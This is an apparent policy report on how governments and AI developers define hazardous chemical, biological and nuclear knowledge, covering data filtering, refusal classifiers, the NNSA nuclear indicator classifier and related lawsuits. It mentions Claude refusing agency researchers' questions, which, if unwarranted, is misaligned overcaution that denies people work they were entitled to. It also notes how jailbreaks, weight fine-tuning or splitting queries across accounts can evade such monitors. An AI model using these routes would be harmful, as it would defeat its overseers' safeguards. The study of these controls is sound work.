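# How public bodies define hazardous chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge for AI developers

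## From a list of hazards to a gap in what a model knows

Governments group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one abbreviation, CBRN, because a single use can kill, sicken or contaminate on a large scale. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Making any of these weapons takes materials, equipment and knowledge. States have long controlled the materials and equipment, and they keep part of the nuclear knowledge secret. Much of the relevant chemistry and biology is in open textbooks and journals because doctors, vaccine makers and farmers need it. Specialists call this knowledge dual-use because it serves legitimate science and can also help someone cause harm.

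Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from trillions of words, including scientific text. Their developers worry about uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm compared with other available sources. Some developers remove hazardous documents before training, and others train or filter their models to decline certain requests. Both approaches require deciding what counts as hazardous, and until recently the companies decided this alone. Government testing institutes, a US nuclear weapons agency, the European Union and China's standards bodies now contribute to that decision. How much they contribute depends on the steps that turn a heading in a policy into a restriction in a working model.

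### Following "biological weapons" to a refused request

The process starts with a written policy. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, covers "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear threats" in its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page. Hardly anyone objects to a general category like this, but it settles very little, since an engineer cannot tell from it whether a virology lecture or a question about growing viruses in cell culture falls under "biological". The working definition is the detailed rule that settles such cases for each document and request.

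A list of hazards falls well short of specifying what a model should not know. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) write in *BioTIER*, a test of which biology questions chatbots refuse, that the field lacks "a clear definition of what constitutes 'hazardous' information". They propose a hazard taxonomy, a tiered list of what counts as dangerous. The narrowest tier holds topics such as evading the screening of DNA orders, which they would exclude from training data and have models refuse to discuss with general users. A middle tier, including general methods of virus engineering, would stay open to vetted scientists. Models should always answer questions about everything else, including high-level questions about bioweapons. Two virologists could agree entirely on what "biological weapons" means and still disagree about which topics belong in the middle tier.

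Someone then has to produce examples. For BioTIER, 15 specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions by hand and kept only those that won consensus through three rounds of review. OpenAI teaches its models when to refuse using real user conversations, machine-written examples and mixtures of the two, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model. Labelled examples can also train a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories such as concerning and benign. The classifier can then label millions of texts that no specialist has read, though it may mislabel some of them.

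A classifier usually gives each text a score, and a person has to choose the cut-off score at which the restriction starts. Lowering the cut-off catches more hazardous passages but also restricts more ordinary microbiology. The choice depends on how much useful science a developer will give up for a given reduction in risk, and no fact about biology settles it.

The last step is to remove a document or refuse a request. When someone asks GPT-6 Astra a biology question, the model's training may lead it to decline. Separately, a fast classifier checks whether the conversation touches a restricted field. If it does, a second model classifies the response under OpenAI's threat taxonomy and blocks it if it counts as high-risk. Blocked responses go well beyond weapons and include help with dual-use laboratory work, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. The boundary also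 depends on who is asking. OpenAI can apply a stricter one in high-risk cases, and it runs a programme that gives vetted life-science organisations more than the public gets. A single product therefore uses several working definitions of one general category.

Test results depend on whose definition of hazardous knowledge the test uses. On OpenAI's own test set, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biological requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones. SecureBio, the non-profit behind BioTIER, tested a version with safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. The tests also differ in method, so the gap is not due to differing definitions alone. Still, a model can score almost perfectly against its developer's policy and answer about a sixth of the requests that outside specialists think it should refuse.

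Companies also decide when the strongest safeguards apply by setting capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer's own policy requires more protection. Anthropic recently rewrote one of these, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Its threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. The company made this change because its view of how much help is too much had changed, not because of a discovery about pathogens.

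### Data, behaviour and conversation filters

A restriction can act in three places, and the difference decides what a public body can claim to have changed.

In pretraining data filtering, the developer removes selected documents before pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from text, so the model never learns from them. A developer can instead leave the data unfiltered and train the finished model to refuse. The model still has the knowledge, and a user may extract it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the refusal training. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone with the skill can train the refusals away. Conversation filters leave both the data and the model unchanged. They are separate classifiers that score users' requests and the model's answers, and stop the exchange when a score is too high.

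*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) notes that further training can rapidly undo unlearning, the erasure of knowledge after pretraining, whereas filtering the data holds up better. The paper also tests combining a filter with active suppression during pretraining to keep medical knowledge out of a model. A model with one billion parameters (adjustable weights) trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

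Conversation filters also protect only the traffic they run on, and they leave the model's knowledge unchanged. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's risk report, reported that the company's biological classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Some 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on those platforms during that period. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse.

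Public bodies have so far been involved mostly in testing and conversation filters. Government institutes test models before public release. *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier that Anthropic developed with a US nuclear weapons agency to monitor live conversations. Neither activity removes documents from training data. The exceptions are China's standards, which address training data directly, and a research filter described in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which the UK's AI Security Institute helped to build.

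### Anthropic's filtering experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that covered every step from a written rule to models trained without the removed documents.

The team had no labelled documents to test its classifiers on, so it generated them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The harmless documents were the model's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam for language models. For the harmful ones, the team used answers to questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, given by a version of the model that would answer anything. The researchers then compared six ways of telling the two kinds apart. The method that needed the least computation searched for names on a list of sensitive CBRN terms. One of the most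 computationally demanding gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a "constitution", a set of written rules about CBRN content, and asked it to flag violations. Another method trained a much smaller model on labelled examples.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the written rules did best on the artificial documents, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of a possible 1. The F1 score combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The small trained model scored 0.94. Running the large model over an entire training corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small one to screen the corpus and tried adding the large one as a second step. This backfired, as models trained on data filtered in both steps did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

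Chen and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that real web documents differ from artificial ones. The other is that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt, whereas a model might learn it from labelled examples. If the second reason is right, a public body could write a careful policy and the examples chosen inside the company could still determine what counts as hazardous.

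The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered. The filter removed every document that scored above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP was 30.8% with filtering and 33.7% without. Since guessing yields 25%, filtering reduced the margin above chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and school and university science showed no significant drop. When the team filtered more aggressively, performance fell most in ordinary chemistry and biology, as one would expect from the dual-use problem.

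In absolute terms, the effect is under three percentage points, on medium-sized models that did only modestly better than guessing before any filtering. WMDP supplied the questions behind the harmful sample documents and also measured the outcome, so both the filter and the evaluation could miss a hazard that its questions don't cover. The researchers read a sample of the flagged documents and found that they matched what Anthropic had meant to remove, but did not compare them with any outside definition. They left to later work the question of whether further training could restore the knowledge.

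Later accounts of filtering training data differ. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that filters tokens, the word fragments a model reads, rather than whole documents. The method was more effective in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, training on the filtered data amounted to a 7,000-fold slowdown in computing terms for learning medicine, the field the researchers had chosen to remove. An Anthropic employee who works on safeguards has since described more limited results at the company. The employee said that removing only text about chemical and biological weapons had a small effect, that removing enough to matter would probably also remove a broad range of useful science, and that models that can search for information depend less on what they have memorised. Both accounts can be right, because removing all of medicine is easier than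 removing only the dangerous part of biology.

### What developers say about the models they release

The Anthropic study covers experimental models and does not commit the company to filtering the models it sells. The clearest statement about a released model is in the model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, a pair of models with public weights. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a companion paper, adds that OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets, which is a blunter measure than filtering because it removes documents whether or not they are dangerous.

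Disclosures of this kind are rare. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who leads the research non-profit EleutherAI, said that large companies have the means to filter, "and who knows if they do it". She attributed their silence to competition and worry about copyright claims.

OpenAI's latest documents are vaguer about filtering than the gpt-oss card. The training data section of the GPT-6 Astra system card names only one specific aim of filtering, which is to reduce personal information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". OpenAI listed general techniques in the form's field on removing illegal content and entered "N/A" in an optional field on other data processing. Dual-use biology is mostly legal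 to publish, so a developer can complete the form without revealing whether it removed any. OpenAI may well have applied CBRN filters to Astra, but these passages don't show whether it did.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another new language model, uses "safety filtering" to refer to personal data and content unsuitable for the workplace rather than weapons. It leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work.

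### Legitimacy, capture or a new label

A government body that joins this work may be doing one of three things, and each would leave different evidence.

A public definition may make the restriction legitimate. A biologist whose question a chatbot refuses has no say in how OpenAI classifies hazards, but can in principle hold a public agency to account. Establishing legitimacy would take public reasons for the definition and a way to contest it, such as a consultation, an appeal or a legislature able to change it, as well as an official name on the document. OpenAI withholds the details of its biological threat scenarios because they might help an attacker, and shows them only to selected outside reviewers. A public agency would have similar grounds for keeping its list of indicators secret, but it could still publish its reasoning and its procedure for objections.

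The body may instead be letting companies shape the rules meant to bind them. Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, through money, staff, information or shared assumptions. Information is the obvious channel here, since companies hold the models, the user conversations and much of the testing experience. Evidence of capture would be company influence on the content of a definition, such as a clause that began in a company's draft or a threshold set just above what the company's current models can do. Meetings and joint projects prove little by themselves, because an agency can't define a model's hazards without examining the model.

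A public body may also merely relabel a company's own judgment, presenting it as a public standard without changing its content. Comparing the working definition before and after the agency became involved can help detect this. If the developer still removes the same documents from the training data and the model still refuses the same requests, the agency has changed only the label. An agency that examined a sound definition and left it alone would produce the same result, so it also matters whether the agency had enough information and authority to demand a change. The comparison is hard to make from outside because developers publish their general categories far more readily than their labelled examples and cut-offs.

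## A nuclear weapons agency writes the indicators: the NNSA and Anthropic

The US government defined hazardous nuclear knowledge decades before any AI developer needed a definition. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies or removes it.

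For most other American secrets, an official examines information that the government produced or controls, judges that its release would damage national security, and classifies it. Restricted Data needs no such decision. A new idea for a warhead is secret from the moment someone has it, which is why lawyers call this kind of information "born secret". The Act does not limit the rule to people who work for the government. Read literally, it covers a physicist working at home from library books. It might also cover a paragraph that a chatbot writes, which the drafters had no reason to consider in 1954.

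The government tested the literal reading in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a journalist who thought that secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons, had no security clearance. He had worked out the basic design from unclassified reading, visits to weapons plants and interviews. The government sued to stop publication, and Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that March. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he worried that it might let a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, which is close to what AI developers now call uplift.

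The injunction did not last. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found detailed weapons reports that officials had mistakenly declassified on open library shelves at Los Alamos. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from an amateur researcher that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the suit, the magazine published, and no appeals court decided whether Congress may make a private person's ideas secret from the moment the person has them.

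Morland had assembled a sensitive account from mostly public information, and a language model trained on the public internet has far more of it to draw on. The government's suit also backfired by confirming that he had got something right, which matters for anyone who writes a list of nuclear hazards.

### Why a company cannot write this test alone

To test whether its model gives dangerous biological answers, a company can hire virologists and check the replies against published papers. Answers about nuclear weapon design are harder to check. An accurate answer key would contain Restricted Data, which staff without a clearance may not hold. Published accounts mix correct statements with wrong ones, and only someone who knows the classified facts can reliably separate them.

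Developers admit this limit in their system cards. In its card for o1, a model released in December 2024, OpenAI reported that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data in its nuclear tests and so could not assess certain steps in making a weapon. It wrote that a comprehensive assessment would need the Department of Energy. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own. It relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, which shared only high-level results and guidance with the company.

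The agency therefore had knowledge that Anthropic could not buy or work out for itself. In biology, by contrast, most of the leading experts work in universities and companies and publish what they find.

### From red-teaming to a list of indicators

The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful results out of a system. The work took place in a top secret environment, where Anthropic believes no frontier model had been placed before. There, testers can ask classified questions and compare the answers with what they know. The pilot ran until February 2025 and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when Anthropic released it. It was separate from the agreements under which the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

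Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found. It told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Without those findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the NNSA's experts extracted anything alarming or only textbook physics.

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's August 2025 announcement of the project, the agency drew on its red-teaming to compile the list and wrote it at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.

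An indicator can identify a subject that deserves attention without containing the fact that makes the subject dangerous, which is presumably how the NNSA could share the list with people without clearances. But if naming a subject would itself reveal something classified, the agency would have had to leave it out or describe it more vaguely, so the list may be weakest on the most sensitive points.

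Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then turned the indicators into a classifier that reads conversations in real time.

Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA had to keep certain information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They used synthetic prompts, which are invented messages, instead. The NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number as more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and the two repeated the process.

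The NNSA thus contributed much more to the working definition than a policy heading. It decided which indicators count, provided the first examples and checked the classifier's results against its own knowledge. Anthropic built the classifier, generated most of the test and decided how much traffic to run through it. Anthropic did not state in its announcement who chose the cut-off score.

### What the accuracy figures imply

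Anthropic reported that in preliminary testing the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, flagged none of the benign prompts, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Its only errors were therefore harmful queries that it missed. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* noted in a correction that 5.2% of the harmful conversations passed as benign.

The rest of this passage is arithmetic on those published figures, and neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has reported its results.

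The three figures fix the mix of prompts in the test. Let *p* be the share of prompts that were concerning. Since the classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, its whole error rate of 3.8% came from missing 5.2% of the concerning ones:

0.052 × *p* = 0.038, so *p* ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the test prompts were concerning. In a set of 300, that is roughly 219 concerning prompts and 81 benign ones. The classifier missed about 11 of the concerning prompts.

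The classifier flagged none of the 81 innocent nuclear conversations in the test, but that sample is too small to show that false alarms do not happen. A classifier that flags 3.6% of such conversations would still have about a 5% chance (0.964^81) of getting through all 81 without an error. The result is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with any false-positive rate from zero to about 3.6%.

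The mix of conversations also matters. Real users rarely ask how to build a nuclear weapon, so the conversations the classifier screens in practice are very different from those in the test. As a hypothetical example, if it screened 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects and one in 1,000 was concerning, it would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning conversations. The other 99,900 conversations would be innocent.

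| Assumed false-positive rate | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of all flags that are concerning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 49% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 3.6% | about 3,600 | 3% |

All four rates are consistent with the published test results. In the best case every flagged conversation deserves attention, and in the worst a reviewer would read nearly 40 flagged conversations to find one that does. Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a single false flag to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%.

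The headline accuracy of 96% is a poor measure of this, because accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and harmless content. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 27% on Anthropic's test and 99.9% on the imagined traffic.

Anthropic used the NNSA's feedback on synthetic prompts to improve the classifier. If the final score came from prompts that had already guided improvements, it would overstate how well the classifier handles new ones. Anthropic did not specify in its announcement whether the last round used fresh prompts.

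### What happened on real conversations

When Anthropic announced the project, it had already deployed the classifier on an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic. It called the deployment experimental and reported that the classifier also performed well there.

It also reported false alarms, which rules out the top row of the table. When news from the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged conversations in which people were only discussing those events. A second step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, reviewed many flagged conversations together and correctly classified them as discussion of the news.

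The episode exposes a weakness in the test set. Anthropic acknowledges that the synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful or benign exchanges, whereas real conversations often fall into grey areas. One such grey area is a surge of worried questions about another country's enrichment programme, which someone writing test prompts when the subject was out of the news might not think of. The second step makes such errors less harmful, since a flag that the summarizer clears probably doesn't affect the user. It also moves part of the decision away from the NNSA's indicators, because Anthropic's own summarizing system and staff make the final judgement in disputed cases. The announcement describes no NNSA check on that stage.

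As evidence that the classifier catches what it should, Anthropic reported that it had flagged deliberately concerning prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who were doing routine testing and didn't know the classifier was running. This was a fair blind test but a fairly easy one, because red-teamers tend to write prompts that look alarming. A state weapons programme could split its work into ordinary questions about metallurgy or electronics and spread them over many accounts. There is no published figure for how many of those questions the classifier would flag.

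### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, challenged the basis of the project in WIRED in October 2025. She argued that if the NNSA had tested a model that was never trained on sensitive nuclear material, a reassuring result would not show that the agency's questions were thorough, because the model might simply have lacked the knowledge to answer them. She thought a classifier built on such an inconclusive result and common nuclear knowledge would fall well short of what nuclear specialists mean by safeguards. She also questioned whether largely unregulated companies should have access to such sensitive national security information.

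Anthropic replied that much of its safety work is proactive. It described the classifier as one of the systems it builds to catch risks that future models may pose.

Khlaaf and Anthropic disagree mainly about where dangerous nuclear ability would come from. If it depends on secret data, a model trained on public text will not have it, and filtering the model's conversations would serve no purpose. If it can arise from combining open sources, a more capable model might acquire it without any leak. Morland's article gives Anthropic limited support. He reached the basic design without classified documents, but he had months of interviews to help him and described only a principle. Building a device also takes fissile material, precise engineering and much knowledge that nobody writes down.

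Khlaaf's argument is stronger against the red-teaming than against the list of indicators. A weak model can make a test uninformative, but the NNSA's experts know which subjects matter in weapons work whether or not Claude 3 Sonnet could discuss them. However, the agency drew on the red-teaming to compile the indicators, and the models it tested are now several generations old. A list that relies on what those models got wrong, or nearly right, could miss what a stronger one makes possible. Publishing even a summary of the pilot's findings would help to show how far this concern applies.

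Her point about access is harder to answer from the public record. The NNSA controlled what it disclosed and wrote the list to suit its audience, so Anthropic's staff did not need to see the underlying secrets. But an unclassified list of what a weapons agency finds suspicious is still useful to a foreign intelligence service, and a private company now holds it.

### A list that the public cannot read

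The indicators are secret for a sound reason. Anyone who read them would learn which subjects to avoid mentioning and, as with the suit against *The Progressive*, which rumours the government takes seriously. The secrecy also has consequences apart from the general question of whether an unpublished rule can be legitimate.

Anthropic describes the nuclear classifier as a tool for monitoring, so a user it flags by mistake, such as a nuclear engineering student, has little chance of finding out. Outside researchers have no output to count either. When a chatbot refuses a question, the user can see it, and researchers can measure refusals by sending in hundreds of questions, as SecureBio did in biology. The published test covers educational, medical and research discussions, but only Anthropic and perhaps the NNSA can know how the classifier treats arms control analysts or historians of the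 bomb.

The people who built the classifier also work with incomplete information, because they know the indicators but not the agency's classified reasons for them. Without those reasons, it is harder for them to recognise the same danger in different words, and they must guess or ask when a conversation falls between two indicators. Repeated checks with the NNSA made up for this, so the quality of the definition depends on the agency's continued involvement.

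A court partly solved a similar problem in the *Progressive* case in 1979. It sealed some filings, and lawyers with security clearances read material that their clients could not. Cleared reviewers from outside Anthropic and the NNSA could examine the indicators in the same way and say publicly whether they are too broad. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any such review.

### Sharing the method with other developers

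Anthropic hoped its competitors would copy the arrangement. It promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so that others could build similar safeguards "if they choose". A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

The announcement did not name any developer that had agreed to do so, and its wording suggests that each would need its own arrangement with the NNSA. A company could also run such a classifier without publicising it, as Anthropic did with its own red-teamers. But if only one developer uses the indicators, they protect only that developer's products. A determined user can take the same question to another chatbot, or to a model with public weights, where no company monitors the conversation.

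Anthropic's own published assessments now include less about nuclear risk. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, revealed little about it but still had a heading for conclusions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, covers chemical and biological weapons under the corresponding heading, sets two thresholds for those weapons only, and lists no nuclear evaluation in its table of contents. However, Anthropic may well still be running the classifier on Claude's traffic.

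### The federal government breaks with Anthropic

Relations between Anthropic and the Energy Department were good until early 2026. In late 2025, Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership under the department's Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science. The partnership could reach all 17 national laboratories. Anthropic listed the nuclear classifier among its past projects with the department.

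The break came from a dispute with the Pentagon that was unrelated to the indicators. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human involvement. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a penalty the government usually reserves for companies from adversarial countries, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*. Agencies had six months to switch to other suppliers.

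Within days the State, Treasury and Health departments had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson was more guarded, saying that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The statement did not mention the classifier.

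The order fitted the nuclear project badly, because it told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in this project the agency supplied expertise to the company. Anthropic could keep running the classifier it had already built, but the NNSA has to use Claude to red-team the model and to do new rounds of checking. The order was therefore most likely to disrupt updates to the definition, while the 2025 version stayed in place.

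### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in March. The government had designated it a supply chain risk under two different statutes, so the dispute went to two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the designation and blocked enforcement of the order to all federal agencies, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that she found the government had punished the company for speech that the First Amendment protects and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

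At a hearing in July, government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate one as it would a piece of hardware. By then the NNSA, another part of the government, had spent a year examining Claude in a classified setting. The agency was asking a narrower question, whether the model would give out nuclear weapons information, and red-teaming cannot rule out every hidden fault. But the NNSA's work shows that an agency with the right experts can learn enough about an opaque model to help write a rule for it.

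The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of the designation before it. On 25 September it voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon supply chains under a procurement law that defines the risk more broadly, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The majority held that this law does not require hostile intent by the supplier.

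Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The law firm's analysis names neither the agency nor the subject of the questions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the problems, but the court still counted them as evidence.

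The government wants a model that tells the public nothing useful about weapons but readily answers its own scientists' questions. Refusals that a company trains into the model, or gaps that it leaves in the training data, remain when a weapons laboratory uses the model. A conversation filter like the NNSA classifier is separate from the model, so the company can leave it off for a cleared customer. A developer that sells to the government now has a commercial reason to prefer conversation filters, even though research on filtering training data suggests that removing the data may better withstand attempts to undo the restriction.

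On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree.

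The surviving exclusion applies to Pentagon contracts, and the NNSA belongs to the Energy Department, so the Washington ruling does not prevent further nuclear work. The California ruling does not require any. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, and the same presumably holds for an agency choosing whose models to test. The NNSA joined the project voluntarily and can leave it. Anthropic has not publicly committed to keeping the classifier running or to consulting the agency before changing it.

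## The United States tests by agreement and names categories in state law

The NNSA's project with Anthropic concerned one developer and one kind of weapon. A small civilian office in the US Commerce Department has the wider job of testing models from several companies for biological, chemical and cyber risks. It cannot license a model, order a change or stop a release. It has had three names since 2023, and its purpose has changed with them.

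### An institute with three names

The Biden administration founded the office as the US AI Safety Institute after an executive order on AI in October 2023. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate companies. The executive order described a dangerous model in unusually concrete terms. One warning sign was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use a CBRN weapon. The order also required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes.

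President Trump revoked the order, and with it the federal description, on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June the Commerce Secretary turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI the lead in evaluating the most capable models for national security risks, alongside agencies with expertise in CBRN weapons and explosives. The plan's biosecurity section also called for CAISI to build and update such evaluations with security agencies and research institutions.

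CAISI's latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change came from an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order changes no statute and places no duty on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

According to NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current mission is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These are general categories. "Biosecurity" could cover a crop disease as well as an engineered virus, and the page does not specify how much help from a model would count as a risk in any of the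 three fields.

Besides testing for such hazards, the centre assesses foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour, tracks international competition, and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, including the spread of AI through the American economy and competition with China. None of the five mentioned chemical or biological hazards, although the centre may well have treated them as part of secure deployment.

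### What the companies agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had by then renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

The agreements allow the government to examine models before and after public release. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement describes the terms in general language and does not reproduce the agreements. It also does not break down the evaluations by subject, so readers cannot tell from it how often the centre has tested for biological or chemical knowledge.

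Developers often give testers versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure the knowledge the model contains, including anything a jailbreak might extract. These tests could also check whether filtering the training data has worked, because a filtered model should score poorly even when nothing stops it from answering. Testing the finished product with its safeguards on measures how well the refusals and conversation filters work. CAISI has done this second kind of testing jointly with its British counterpart.

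The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which matters most for subjects where the correct answers are secret. CAISI can draw on expertise from other agencies through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which it convenes. The Biden administration set up this group of government specialists in November 2024, with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. They can take part in evaluations and regularly give feedback on them. Through the taskforce, an agency such as the NNSA could help to test several companies' models without setting up a separate project with each one.

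To run such a test, the testers must choose questions and decide which answers are worrying. They therefore need a working definition of hazardous knowledge, even if they use it only to score a model. The developer receives the findings and decides what to do about them. NIST writes that the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", and it describes no requirement that a company adopt the testers' definition in its training data or refusal policy.

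### Guidance that NIST left in draft

In July 2024 the AI Safety Institute published draft guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), followed by a second draft in January 2025. The guidance covered CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, among other harms, and the second draft added more detailed advice on chemical and biological misuse.

The institute mainly described a procedure. A developer should work out who might misuse a model and how, measure the relevant abilities, protect the model from theft, and have adequate safeguards in place before release. The second draft put more weight on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools and sources. This is close to the idea of uplift, and it means that a correct answer about pathogens is not automatically dangerous. But the institute let each developer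 decide how much marginal risk was too much, so two companies could follow its advice carefully and reach different conclusions about the same virology question.

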